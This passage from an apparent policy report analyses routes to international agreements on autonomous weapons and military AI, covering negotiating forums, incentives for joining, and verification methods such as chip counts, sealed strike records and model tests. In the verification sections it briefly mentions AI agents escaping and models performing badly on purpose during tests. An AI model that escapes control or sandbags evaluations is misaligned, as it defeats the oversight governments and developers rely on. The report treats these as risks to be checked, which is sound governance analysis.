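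Voting for such a text is easy, however, because it passes the work to a body where Russia can stop it. A better measure of commitment is how many governments have said they are ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70, of which 66 were CCW parties. Those 66 are about half of the convention's members, and the total is well under half of the 163.

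Support in the Assembly changes with the subject. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI in general by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions and only Russia and North Korea against. It was easy to support because it affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. The December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command got about a quarter fewer votes in favour than the resolution on autonomous weapons in the same session. Every nuclear-armed country except China, India and Pakistan voted against the nuclear command resolution.

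Besides passing resolutions, the Assembly can adopt a treaty text, or call a conference to write one, by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China, India and Russia were among the 23 countries that abstained.

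Adopting a treaty by majority vote doesn't necessarily shut China out for good. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, seven years after abstaining in the vote to adopt it. But China exports fewer arms than the United States or Russia, and may have given up little by joining. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to. India and Russia have stayed out.

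The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the risk of moving a treaty to another forum to get around one country's objection. India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, and the UN General Assembly adopted it anyway. India has never signed the treaty, which cannot enter into force without India's ratification.

### A separate treaty conference of willing states

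Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the UN, as the countries behind the Mine Ban Treaty did. The closest precedent is the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. In November 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiating a ban. Norway hosted a meeting of interested governments in Oslo three months later, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

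More than 110 countries have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Brazil have not. Brazil makes cluster munitions and now leads the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

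A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way would probably have a similar membership. The 70 or so governments ready to negotiate include neither the United States nor Russia, and India prefers the CCW. Pakistan calls for a ban, but it did not join the landmine or cluster munitions treaties while India stayed out, so it may not keep supporting a ban that would bind Pakistan but not India. Developing countries would gain a lot, because Egypt, Nigeria, Vietnam and the others outside the CCW could negotiate as equals and no single country could delete provisions they wanted.

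Threatening to move negotiations out of the CCW may achieve more than moving them. In November 2007, while the Oslo Process was under way outside the CCW, the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate" a proposal on cluster munitions, a word that Russia refused in 2026. The United States and other military powers then supported a weaker protocol, which failed in 2011 because about 50 countries objected that it would make the weapons acceptable again. Because the CCW decides by consensus, countries that want strict rules can also veto a text, as Austria or Mexico could do in 2028 if the text only restates existing law.

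Campaigners disagree about when to leave the CCW. Løvold thinks serious states must now work elsewhere. Rauf expects the decision to depend on what the CCW produces by 2028 and on whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to leave. Waiting is the better choice if states keep working in the meantime, because the 2027 sessions will show whether Russia has new instructions, and China has said it wants the CCW to do this work. A government that leaves in early 2027 would give China a good reason to stay away from whatever follows.

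Waiting for the CCW's outcome is risky because the First Committee usually finishes in early November, just before the CCW's parties meet. If the CCW failed in November 2028, supporters would have to wait almost a year for the committee's next session. They could avoid this by passing a resolution in October 2028 that calls a treaty conference for 2029 unless the CCW has agreed on a binding protocol by then. Russia could not veto that resolution, and it would know that refusing a protocol again would lead to the conference.

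### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

The REAIM summits on military AI avoid the veto in another way, by having the hosts finish the text of a declaration and letting each government decide whether to endorse it.

| Summit | Countries that endorsed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
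| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Attendance in Spain was still high, at 85 countries, so governments evidently found the meetings worth attending even when they wouldn't sign. Russia was on none of the three lists.

China refused to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, which called for human control over actions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Peru, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use them. The second promise is narrower, which may fully explain why China accepted it. But the drafting process may also have mattered, because China helped write the Peru statement and was only offered the Seoul one, and its diplomats regularly object to rules that small groups prepare for everyone else.

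The United States ran a parallel effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it announced at the Hague summit in February 2023 and revised that November. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Japan and Ukraine, but not China, Russia or India. The endorsers promise to review new systems for legality, put senior officials in charge of the most dangerous uses, train operators, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The revised version dropped the first version's call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

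These promises suit armies that already cooperate and want common practices before they have a treaty. They also give a starting point to defence ministries that have no policy yet, as in many developing countries. They are a poor way to bring in China, which did not write the declaration and has little reason to let Washington define responsible conduct. The United States declined to endorse the text in Spain, so the remaining supporters would need a new sponsor, most likely South Korea or the Netherlands because they began the summits.

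### The G20 and the forums that only discuss

Britain will lead the G20 in 2027. The group includes most of the countries that matter for autonomous weapons, among them the United States, China, Russia, India, Turkey, Brazil and South Korea. It also includes six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons. The African Union joined in 2023, and its 55 member countries share one seat. Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Ukraine are not members.

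The G20 cannot write a treaty, and its leaders' declarations are not legally binding. But the leaders can sometimes agree on wording that diplomats elsewhere cannot. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China and Russia both accepted a leaders' declaration in Bali that called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

Britain's announced aim for the G20 is common standards for AI, a civilian matter. It could add one sentence on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch, which the United States and China have already accepted between themselves. India and Russia would then have to agree or object in front of the other leaders. The G20 has been fragile, as the United States boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg, so Britain should not plan anything that needs months of drafting.

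Other meetings are useful mainly for preparation. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is not allowed to discuss military uses, and UNIDIR, which held a forum in October 2026, cannot adopt rules. Officials from small countries can still use such meetings to learn the subject and find allies before the negotiations begin, without political risk.

### Matching the route to the restriction

The CCW is the right place to negotiate on autonomous weapons as long as there is a real chance that Russia and the United States will accept binding rules, and the General Assembly is the right place to set the deadline for them to do so. A treaty among willing states becomes the better choice when its members would gain from it even if the great powers stayed out. That is plausible for Latin America and much of Africa, where most governments do not make these weapons and fear insurgents using them, but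 much less plausible for Poland or Japan.

None of the six routes is well suited to an agreement on human control of nuclear launch. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, and the nuclear powers can ignore a majority in the Assembly, as six of them did in 2025. The practical course is a joint statement by the United States and China that the other seven nuclear powers join one at a time. Russia, India, Britain and France could be brought in at the G20. The Assembly's yearly vote would then be an occasion to ask the remaining governments why they had not joined.

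AI help with biological weapons should be negotiated under the Biological Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined. That convention also works by consensus, which allowed the United States to end the talks on inspections in 2001. If the United States blocks an agreement again, the UN General Assembly could adopt a text by vote, but inspectors would have no right to enter laboratories in the United States, or in China if it also stayed out.

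## Writing terms that bring countries in and keep them in

Wherever the agreement is negotiated, each government will ask whether it would be better off inside or outside it. Drafters can influence the answer with money, extra time to comply, access to technology, trade restrictions on countries that stay out, and the rule for when the treaty takes effect. Earlier treaties have included all of these.

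### Money and extra time

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators. By June 1990 it had about 60 parties, which accounted for more than 90% of the production and consumption of these chemicals. China and India, with over a third of the world's people, had not joined, and most of their people did not yet own a refrigerator.

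The 1987 text already gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to make each cut. India still thought it discriminated against them. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members added better terms, which UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets out (UNEP is the UN's environment programme):

- Richer members would pay into a fund covering the extra cost of switching to substitutes, such as converting a factory.
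- Seven developing and seven other countries would run the fund, and any vote needed a majority of both groups.
- Developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology arriving. If they didn't arrive, a country could report this, and nobody could start proceedings against it until the members had discussed the matter.

The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties". China and India were the obvious candidates, though the text did not name them, and both delegations said in London that they would recommend joining. Britain offered at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined.

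China joined the protocol on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). The members then raised the protocol's fund to $200 million, the British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). India joined in 1992, and its environment minister chaired that year's meeting.

The $80 million was a first instalment. By 2025 governments had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had approved $4.49 billion in spending, or about $130 million a year, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole* reports grants of $150 million to China and $82 million to India to end CFC production, or $3,000 to $3,600 per tonne of annual output. Developing countries have since phased out CFCs completely.

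The money seems to have mattered more than the extra time. In 1992 the chair of the fund's committee reported that most of the first nine countries with approved plans had promised to keep to the rich countries' schedule. But by June 1991 the fund had received only $12.7 million of the $53 million pledged for that year, and UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) records complaints that a great many countries had still not paid. An AI agreement should require donors to pay before the recipients' duties begin.

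Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the protocol's success to its fund and technology transfer but doubts that other treaties can copy it. The doubt is justified for weapons. A factory could replace one refrigerant with another that cooled about as well, but an army that gives up an autonomous weapon may have no equivalent replacement, so nobody can work out the extra cost of switching.

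A fund would suit duties whose costs governments can estimate, such as supervising laboratories, checking orders for custom DNA, or reviewing whether new weapons are lawful. Extra time would suit the same duties, and it could also help armies that must modify weapons they already own. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed ten years for destroying stockpiles, with a possible five more, and Russia and the United States both missed even the extended deadline. Extra time would not suit a ban on letting AI launch nuclear missiles, because a ten-year delay would defeat the ban's purpose.

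Computing power is the most expensive thing developing countries ask for. The Multilateral Fund has $965 million for 2024 to 2026. That would buy about 32,000 advanced chips at roughly $30,000 each, or some 220 for each of the 144 countries the fund has helped, leaving almost nothing for buildings and electricity. Each country's share would be enough to test models and train engineers but far too small to build a leading model. Drafters should therefore promise computing time for stated purposes and avoid suggesting that members will catch up with the United States or China.

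### Promises of peaceful technology

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. It sets no amounts or deadlines, and no body decides whether a supplier has done enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency does run aid projects in medicine, farming and energy. Members have also never agreed on what the right covers. Iran says it includes enriching uranium, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The United States has long denied that the treaty grants a right to enrich.

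Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention seems more precise. Members may not restrict peaceful trade in chemicals with each other in ways that are incompatible with the convention, and they must review their existing trade rules. The dispute concerns the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly rich countries that has coordinated export controls on chemicals since 1985. In 1992, as the negotiations were ending, its members promised to review their controls with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the convention.

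The controls are still in place, and Iran and other developing countries have argued for decades that they breach Article XI. The suppliers reply that members must also never help anyone make chemical weapons, and that licensing is how they meet that duty. The suppliers have the better legal argument, but their critics can fairly say that the 1992 promise led them to expect more. India was once a critic but joined the Australia Group in 2018, so a country's view can change when it becomes a supplier.

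The dispute used up a lot of goodwill, but it did not keep countries out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. The Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar promise, and its members have a similar dispute. Both will carry over to any AI protocol negotiated there.

An AI agreement could avoid some of this by specifying how many training places and hours of computing time members will provide each year, and what access they will give to shared tools for testing whether a model is safe. It could also require a member that refuses another an export licence for AI technology to give written reasons within 60 days. A committee with equal numbers of developing and other countries would then review the refusal. The committee could not force a sale, but suppliers would have to defend each refusal to the countries affected, which the Australia Group's members have never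 had to do.

### The objection that help spreads weapons

Supplier governments will object that help with AI is also military help. The usual example is India's 1974 nuclear test, which drew on peaceful nuclear assistance, and peaceful and military uses are harder to separate for AI than for nuclear fuel. The chips that forecast storms can also train a drone to recognise vehicles. An engineer who has learned to test a targeting system is better prepared to build one. Even a safety test of an AI model's answers about pathogens can show a weapon maker which questions to ask.

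Drafters can address much of this by choosing help that is more useful for defence than for attack. Under Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member threatened with chemical attack can ask for detectors, protective equipment and medical treatment. The equivalent for AI would be help finding flaws in hospital and power grid software, or investigating an escaped AI agent.

Giving members computing time is safer than giving them chips, because a provider can cut off a user who misuses it. But developing countries fear depending on a provider that can cut them off. The joint committee should therefore decide whether to cut off a member, though the provider should be able to suspend access briefly in an emergency.

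The objection is strongest against giving large numbers of chips to governments with active weapons programmes. It is a weak argument against training officials to review weapons, because most countries can already buy armed drones and download capable models, and a government that cannot test the weapons it buys is more dangerous to civilians than one that can.

### Penalties for staying out

The Chemical Weapons Convention penalises countries that stay out by restricting trade with them. It has banned members from sending the most dangerous chemicals to non-members since it took effect on 29 April 1997. Three years later it also banned trade with non-members in a second group, which includes weapons ingredients with some industrial uses. To sell non-members chemicals from a third group, which are common in industry, an exporter must get a certificate from the buyer's government that nobody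 will use them for weapons.

American chemical companies warned that staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales. The United States and China both ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. Trade was only part of the reason, since a country that had not ratified by then would also have had no say in setting up the treaty's new organisation.

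The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions. Members had to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993, and they planned to ban imports of products containing the chemicals. In June 1991 South Korea was still outside the treaty and warned that drastic cuts might cause unemployment and social unrest, but it had joined by November 1992. The threat to its exports of refrigerators and cars probably helped persuade it.

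Trade limits work when an agreement's members control something the outsider needs and cannot soon replace. In 2020 Canada stopped exporting the camera systems used on Turkey's best-known armed drone, after Azerbaijan used the drone against Armenian forces. Turkey switched to a Turkish-made camera and kept selling the drone. Limits on autonomous weapons would face the same problem, because most parts of a small drone are ordinary commercial goods.

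Limits on trade in advanced AI would be harder to escape but would hurt the members more. The United States and China have over four fifths of the world's AI computing power, so a group that cut off both would mostly hurt itself.

### When the treaty starts

Negotiators can require a certain number of ratifications, a list of named countries, or a mixture of the two.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | In force |
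|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named countries | September 1996 | No |

The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed countries ratify it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a list that would include India, Pakistan and Israel. India regarded this as pressure, refused to sign and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The US Senate rejected the treaty the next year. Nine of the 44 ratifications are now missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match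 the United States.

More than 170 countries have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and its monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests. But no member can demand an inspection on another's territory until the treaty enters into force.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also named countries that had to ratify it before it could take effect, but these were the three that had led the drafting and already wanted the treaty. It took effect without France and China, the other two countries it allowed to keep nuclear weapons, which did not join until 1992.

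An AI agreement should make its entry into force depend on ratification by China or the United States only if the other members' restraint would be worthless without that country, and only if that country has already accepted the text. An agreement between the two on dangerous AI models could meet both conditions. A treaty on autonomous weapons could not, because the United States opposes binding rules and could block them for everyone else by not ratifying. An agreement on human control of nuclear launch need not require any particular country to ratify, because it would help even if only some countries joined.

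The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, offers a useful alternative. A country could ratify it but not be bound until the whole region and certain outside powers had joined, or it could waive those conditions and be bound at once. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but neither waived the conditions until 1994, the year Argentina joined. Brazil took 26 years, so the method is slow, but in the meantime the treaty applied among Mexico and the other countries that had waived the conditions.

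### Robert Trager's standards body

The standards body that Trager proposes in *Foreign Affairs* (December 2026) would avoid the problem of ratification because it would not need a treaty. A summit declaration could create it within months. The body would write safety standards for AI, certify countries whose laws meet them and publicly identify those whose laws do not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already suggested certifying countries in this way, with controls on exports of specialised chips to uncertified countries.

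Trager takes as models the organisations that set rules for aviation, shipping and finance. They judge whether governments regulate their companies properly, rather than inspecting the companies themselves. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. It puts countries with weak rules on a "grey list" or a "black list", and banks then charge more for dealing with them or stop altogether. It wrote new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, far faster than governments could have amended a treaty.

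The AI standards could ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, require outside safety tests, and require close supervision when AI systems develop their own successors. Countries that complied would get access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals, according to a Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. Trager wants the United States and China to have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, though they would have to follow the same rules as everyone else.

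He argues for starting without them if necessary, because the body would still reduce the risks from other countries. American and Chinese companies would also have to meet its standards to keep selling in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf, and to keep buying the equipment and materials that some of those places supply. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make a similar case in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want countries such as India, Brazil and Japan to open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing and independent audits.

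An agreement to refuse untested AI models could plausibly attract countries because each member benefits immediately. A country that refuses these models is safer even if its neighbours accept them, and a company would rather run one set of tests than lose several large customers. The group can therefore begin small and grow, as the Financial Action Task Force did, with China joining in 2007 and India in 2010.

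Permanent seats and consensus would cause trouble later by giving Washington and Beijing the same veto over standards that Russia used at the CCW. The lists would also mainly hurt poorer countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Developing countries would see an AI grey list as the gatekeeping they fear unless they helped write the standards and received help to meet them.

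The body would do little about military uses of AI. An article on the same model in Fortune (2026) argues that finance is a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because private companies build advanced AI while governments ran the nuclear programmes. That difference supports using the model for AI companies but not relying on it for autonomous weapons, which governments order and pay for. Trager accepts that his plan could not stop secret state programmes without tracking chips and inspecting sites. The plan is best suited to the risks of AI helping people make biological weapons and of AI agents escaping, where companies bear the main duty.

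### One participation clause and three refusals

The following clause is for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which many countries want and several military powers resist:

1. The treaty starts six months after 40 countries have joined, at least 20 of them developing countries. It names no country.
2. A country may join on condition that certain others join. Its duties wait until they do, and so does its vote.
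3. The bans bind all other members from the first day. Developing countries get five extra years for duties that need new staff and laws, and longer if the promised help has not arrived.
4. Richer members pay for training, testing and computing time. The fund grows by a fixed amount whenever a large developing country joins, and developing countries hold half the seats on its committee.
5. After three years, members stop selling autonomous weapons to non-members. They may still fight alongside allies that have not joined.
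6. A member may leave with a year's notice. Help stops when it gives notice, and the limits on any equipment it received continue after it leaves.

With about 70 governments ready to negotiate, 40 members is realistic. The clause lets members buy weapons from outsiders. Nigeria flies Chinese armed drones and most of Europe buys American weapons, so a ban on buying would keep many of these countries out. The last rule is a response to North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

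If China refuses to join, the treaty would still start on time. China would lose almost nothing in trade, but it would face political pressure because many of the developing countries it wants to lead would be members. China could instead join on condition that the United States does. It would give up nothing at first, but it would put a commitment on record and make its vague phrase about "mature" conditions much more specific. Japan and the Philippines would probably stay out or attach a condition of their own, so the treaty would change little in East Asia.

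**The United States refuses.** This is the most likely case. President Trump has called the AI industry's warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and even a willing president would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The United States was due to pay a quarter of the first ozone fund. Without a donor of that size, the others would each have to pay a third more. The rule on fighting alongside allies, which the cluster munitions convention also has, would let European members stay in NATO operations. More seriously, China could use the American absence as an excuse for its own. A later administration could still join without renegotiating the text.

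India's response would be the hardest to predict, because some of the terms address its complaints. India could make its membership depend on China and Pakistan, and Pakistan could make its own depend on India. Whether all three joined could then depend on China's decision. India may also see the ban on sales to non-members as another case of "technology denial", and the fund is unlikely to make up for that. India accepted $82 million to stop making CFCs, but CFCs had nothing to do with its defence against two armed neighbours.

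If India stayed out completely, Pakistan would probably follow, and South Asia would have no limits on these weapons. But India's absence would delay the agreement only for countries that had chosen to wait for India, whereas its refusal to join the test ban helps keep that treaty from taking effect for anyone.

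## Checking compliance among countries with unequal means

A government that likes the terms of an agreement will still want to know whether its rivals are complying. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University in Sweden, found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. New agreements with independent inspection peaked in the 1990s, when countries concluded 17 of them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

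### The same drone with different software

A drone that waits for an operator to approve each strike can look exactly like one that does not. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies disarmament, points out that the only difference may be in the control software. His *Verification Is Possible* (2024) argues that the easiest rule to check would be a ban on all armed drones, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

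Inspecting weapons' software would not be enough to verify compliance, because armies would refuse to show it and an owner who passed could load a different version the next day. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018), from a group of scientists who campaign against autonomous weapons, calls it "virtually impossible" to prove that software has no autonomous option. Nuclear weapons are easier to police because they need rare materials and large plants. By contrast, hobbyists have built paintball guns that choose their own targets, according to Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025).

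### Why countries refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal secrets that a rival could use. They say this is why countries do not simply let inspectors in, even though both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

A simplified version of their model shows how much checking an agreement needs. Suppose a country has promised not to build a weapon, and keeping the promise leaves it 14 better off than being caught cheating. Secret work on the weapon costs 1 a year and has a 20% chance of success that year. Success would leave the country 40 better off than being caught, or 26 better off than keeping its promise. A 20% chance of gaining 26 is worth 5.2, so cheating is worth 4.2 after subtracting the cost of the work.

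In the other 80% of cases the work fails, and the country loses 14 if inspectors notice. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors would notice at least three in eight failures, because the expected loss is then at least 0.8 × 0.375 × 14 = 4.2. If the weapon were worth 60 instead of 40, they would have to notice almost three in four, so more useful weapons require more intrusive inspections.

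A country can safely allow inspectors only so much access. Thorough inspections may reveal where its defences are weak, and a rival may then gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If the rival needs more access than the country can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman found this problem in several negotiations. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

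The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections while protecting military secrets. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides settled for inspections at a limited number of places. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

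### The trade-off between the United States and China

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this reasoning to a possible rule that the United States and China must declare any very large training run (the computing work that produces an AI model). The same data centre may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and an army. An inspector checking whether a run was below the size that must be declared could also learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work.

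China would probably find inspections more dangerous than the United States would. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be worse for closed states, because journalists and company reports have already revealed less about them. Inspections could also expose the smuggled chips mentioned earlier. American companies have reason to object too, because inspections could make it easier to steal the design of a leading model.

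Daley thinks that better technology could make checking compliance harder. AI can combine harmless-looking records of power use and chip failures to work out a laboratory's schedule. A country that fears this will hand over less data, and its rival will then have more doubts and demand more access. Politicians also decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven, and the gap helped prevent the ban.

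The best solution would be a device like the missile sensor, which reveals the answer to one question and nothing else. Daley calls this requirement "filterability" and says nobody yet knows whether it can work against a determined state. This approach is more promising for commercial data centres than for nuclear warning systems, where the software itself is the secret.

### Four ways of checking

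| Method | What it examines | What it would catch | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of AI chips and data centres | Sales records, satellite images, power use | Large undeclared data centres | Small or well-hidden sites; what the chips are doing | Usable now for large sites |
| Records kept by weapons | Sealed recordings of attacks | Strikes without an operator | Weapons with no recorder; hasty approvals | Parts exist, but the system needs testing |
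| Tests of models | A model's answers to dangerous requests | Declared models that help weapon makers | Secret models; models altered after the test | In use with companies, not between rivals |
| Incident reports | Whatever governments choose to report | Accidents that a government admits | Accidents and violations that it hides | Could start at once |

**Counts of chips and data centres.** *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder could probably be traced too, but the location of about a million chips would still be unknown.

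Satellites can find most data centres that hold at least 10,000 chips of the H100 class, a widely used Nvidia model. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One automated classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with as many as 100,000 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor groups of as few as 16 chips, which nobody could find from outside.

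A chip count also doesn't show what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody can verify compliance with rules on data centre computing today, but five years of serious effort could make it possible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware checks and found that those a treaty most needs are the least developed. For example, a tamper-proof meter inside each chip would take up to four years to develop and about four more to become widespread.

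Some substitutes for missing verification technology are available sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often replace it, though they bring back the problem of secrecy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that governments could introduce in about a year to establish where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates whistleblower programmes as the most ready of all, because they need no new technology. These programmes work best in countries where an employee can safely accuse the government.

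Counting chips suits an agreement on advanced models. It would do almost nothing about a group that misuses a model it has already downloaded, or about autonomous weapons, since a drone needs only a small commercial chip.

**Records kept by weapons.** Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud first proposed in 2013 that inspectors should check attacks afterwards:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the orders and the names of those responsible. The drone separately records when it fired.
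2. A computer turns each recording into a short code called a hash. Changing any part of the recording would change the code, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from it.
3. A treaty organisation collects the codes, while the army keeps the recordings.
4. Months later, when the recordings no longer help the enemy, the organisation asks for some of them, chosen at random or because an attack looked suspicious. It then checks that they still produce the same codes.

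The control station also sends its code to the drone right after the attack, which shows that the two were in contact. A drone that finished its attack after the enemy jammed its radio would fail this check, and armies want autonomy for exactly this situation. The recordings would show that a person pressed a button, but not whether that person had time to think. The CCW elements allow some autonomous weapons under sufficient human control, so inspectors would still have to argue about what was sufficient.

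An army could leave the recorder off some of its weapons, so investigators would need other evidence as well. Kallenborn suggests examining drones that crash or get shot down. A drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly acted alone, and one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Several hundred drones that react together are unlikely to have had an operator each. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work.

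Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, by agreement with their developers. Dario Amodei's proposal to the Security Council would need such tests to work between governments that distrust each other, which is much harder. China would not send an unreleased model to Washington, and the United States would not give China its most dangerous test questions about pathogens.

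MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from an American institute that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, suggests running only code that both countries have approved, on secured computers. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked. Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested is the one in use, and that it did not perform badly on purpose. These measures would not cover military models that a government never declares, so tests are most useful for public models that could help a small group make a weapon.

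Incident reports reveal only what governments choose to admit. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident until Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, countries had negotiated a convention requiring prompt notice of such accidents. Like radiation, an escaped AI agent leaves traces abroad, but the victim may not know whose agent it was. Reporting would help governments tell an accident from an attack, which is the purpose of the planned US–China channel. But it could not show whether either country was secretly building a forbidden weapon.

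### What confidence-building measures can and cannot do

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and incident notices, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Political scientist Erica Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks that the US–China dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they would not restrain AI development or include verification.

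Lonergan compares them with Cold War practice. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two countries agreed on rules for incidents at sea in 1972 and on setting up centres for reducing nuclear risks in 1987. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises.

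Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked the emails of American politicians when President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The hotline gave Obama no means of enforcing his warning.

These measures are also easy to abandon. European and North American countries agreed to share information about their armed forces, most recently in the Vienna Document of 2011, but Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop. Lonergan warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Still, a country that suddenly departs from an agreed routine gives its rivals an early warning they would not otherwise have had.

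Altmann's sealed records could begin this way, with armies keeping them voluntarily and a trusted intermediary holding the codes. An army accused of an unlawful strike could then prove that its recording was genuine.

### Three answers for countries that cannot check for themselves

Most countries could not inspect a frontier model or a weapon's software even if the owner agreed. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) cites a study that identified 167 drone systems with some autonomous features bought by the African Union and 19 African countries between 2000 and 2024. The buyers have to rely on the sellers' claims about how these systems choose targets and when they hold fire.

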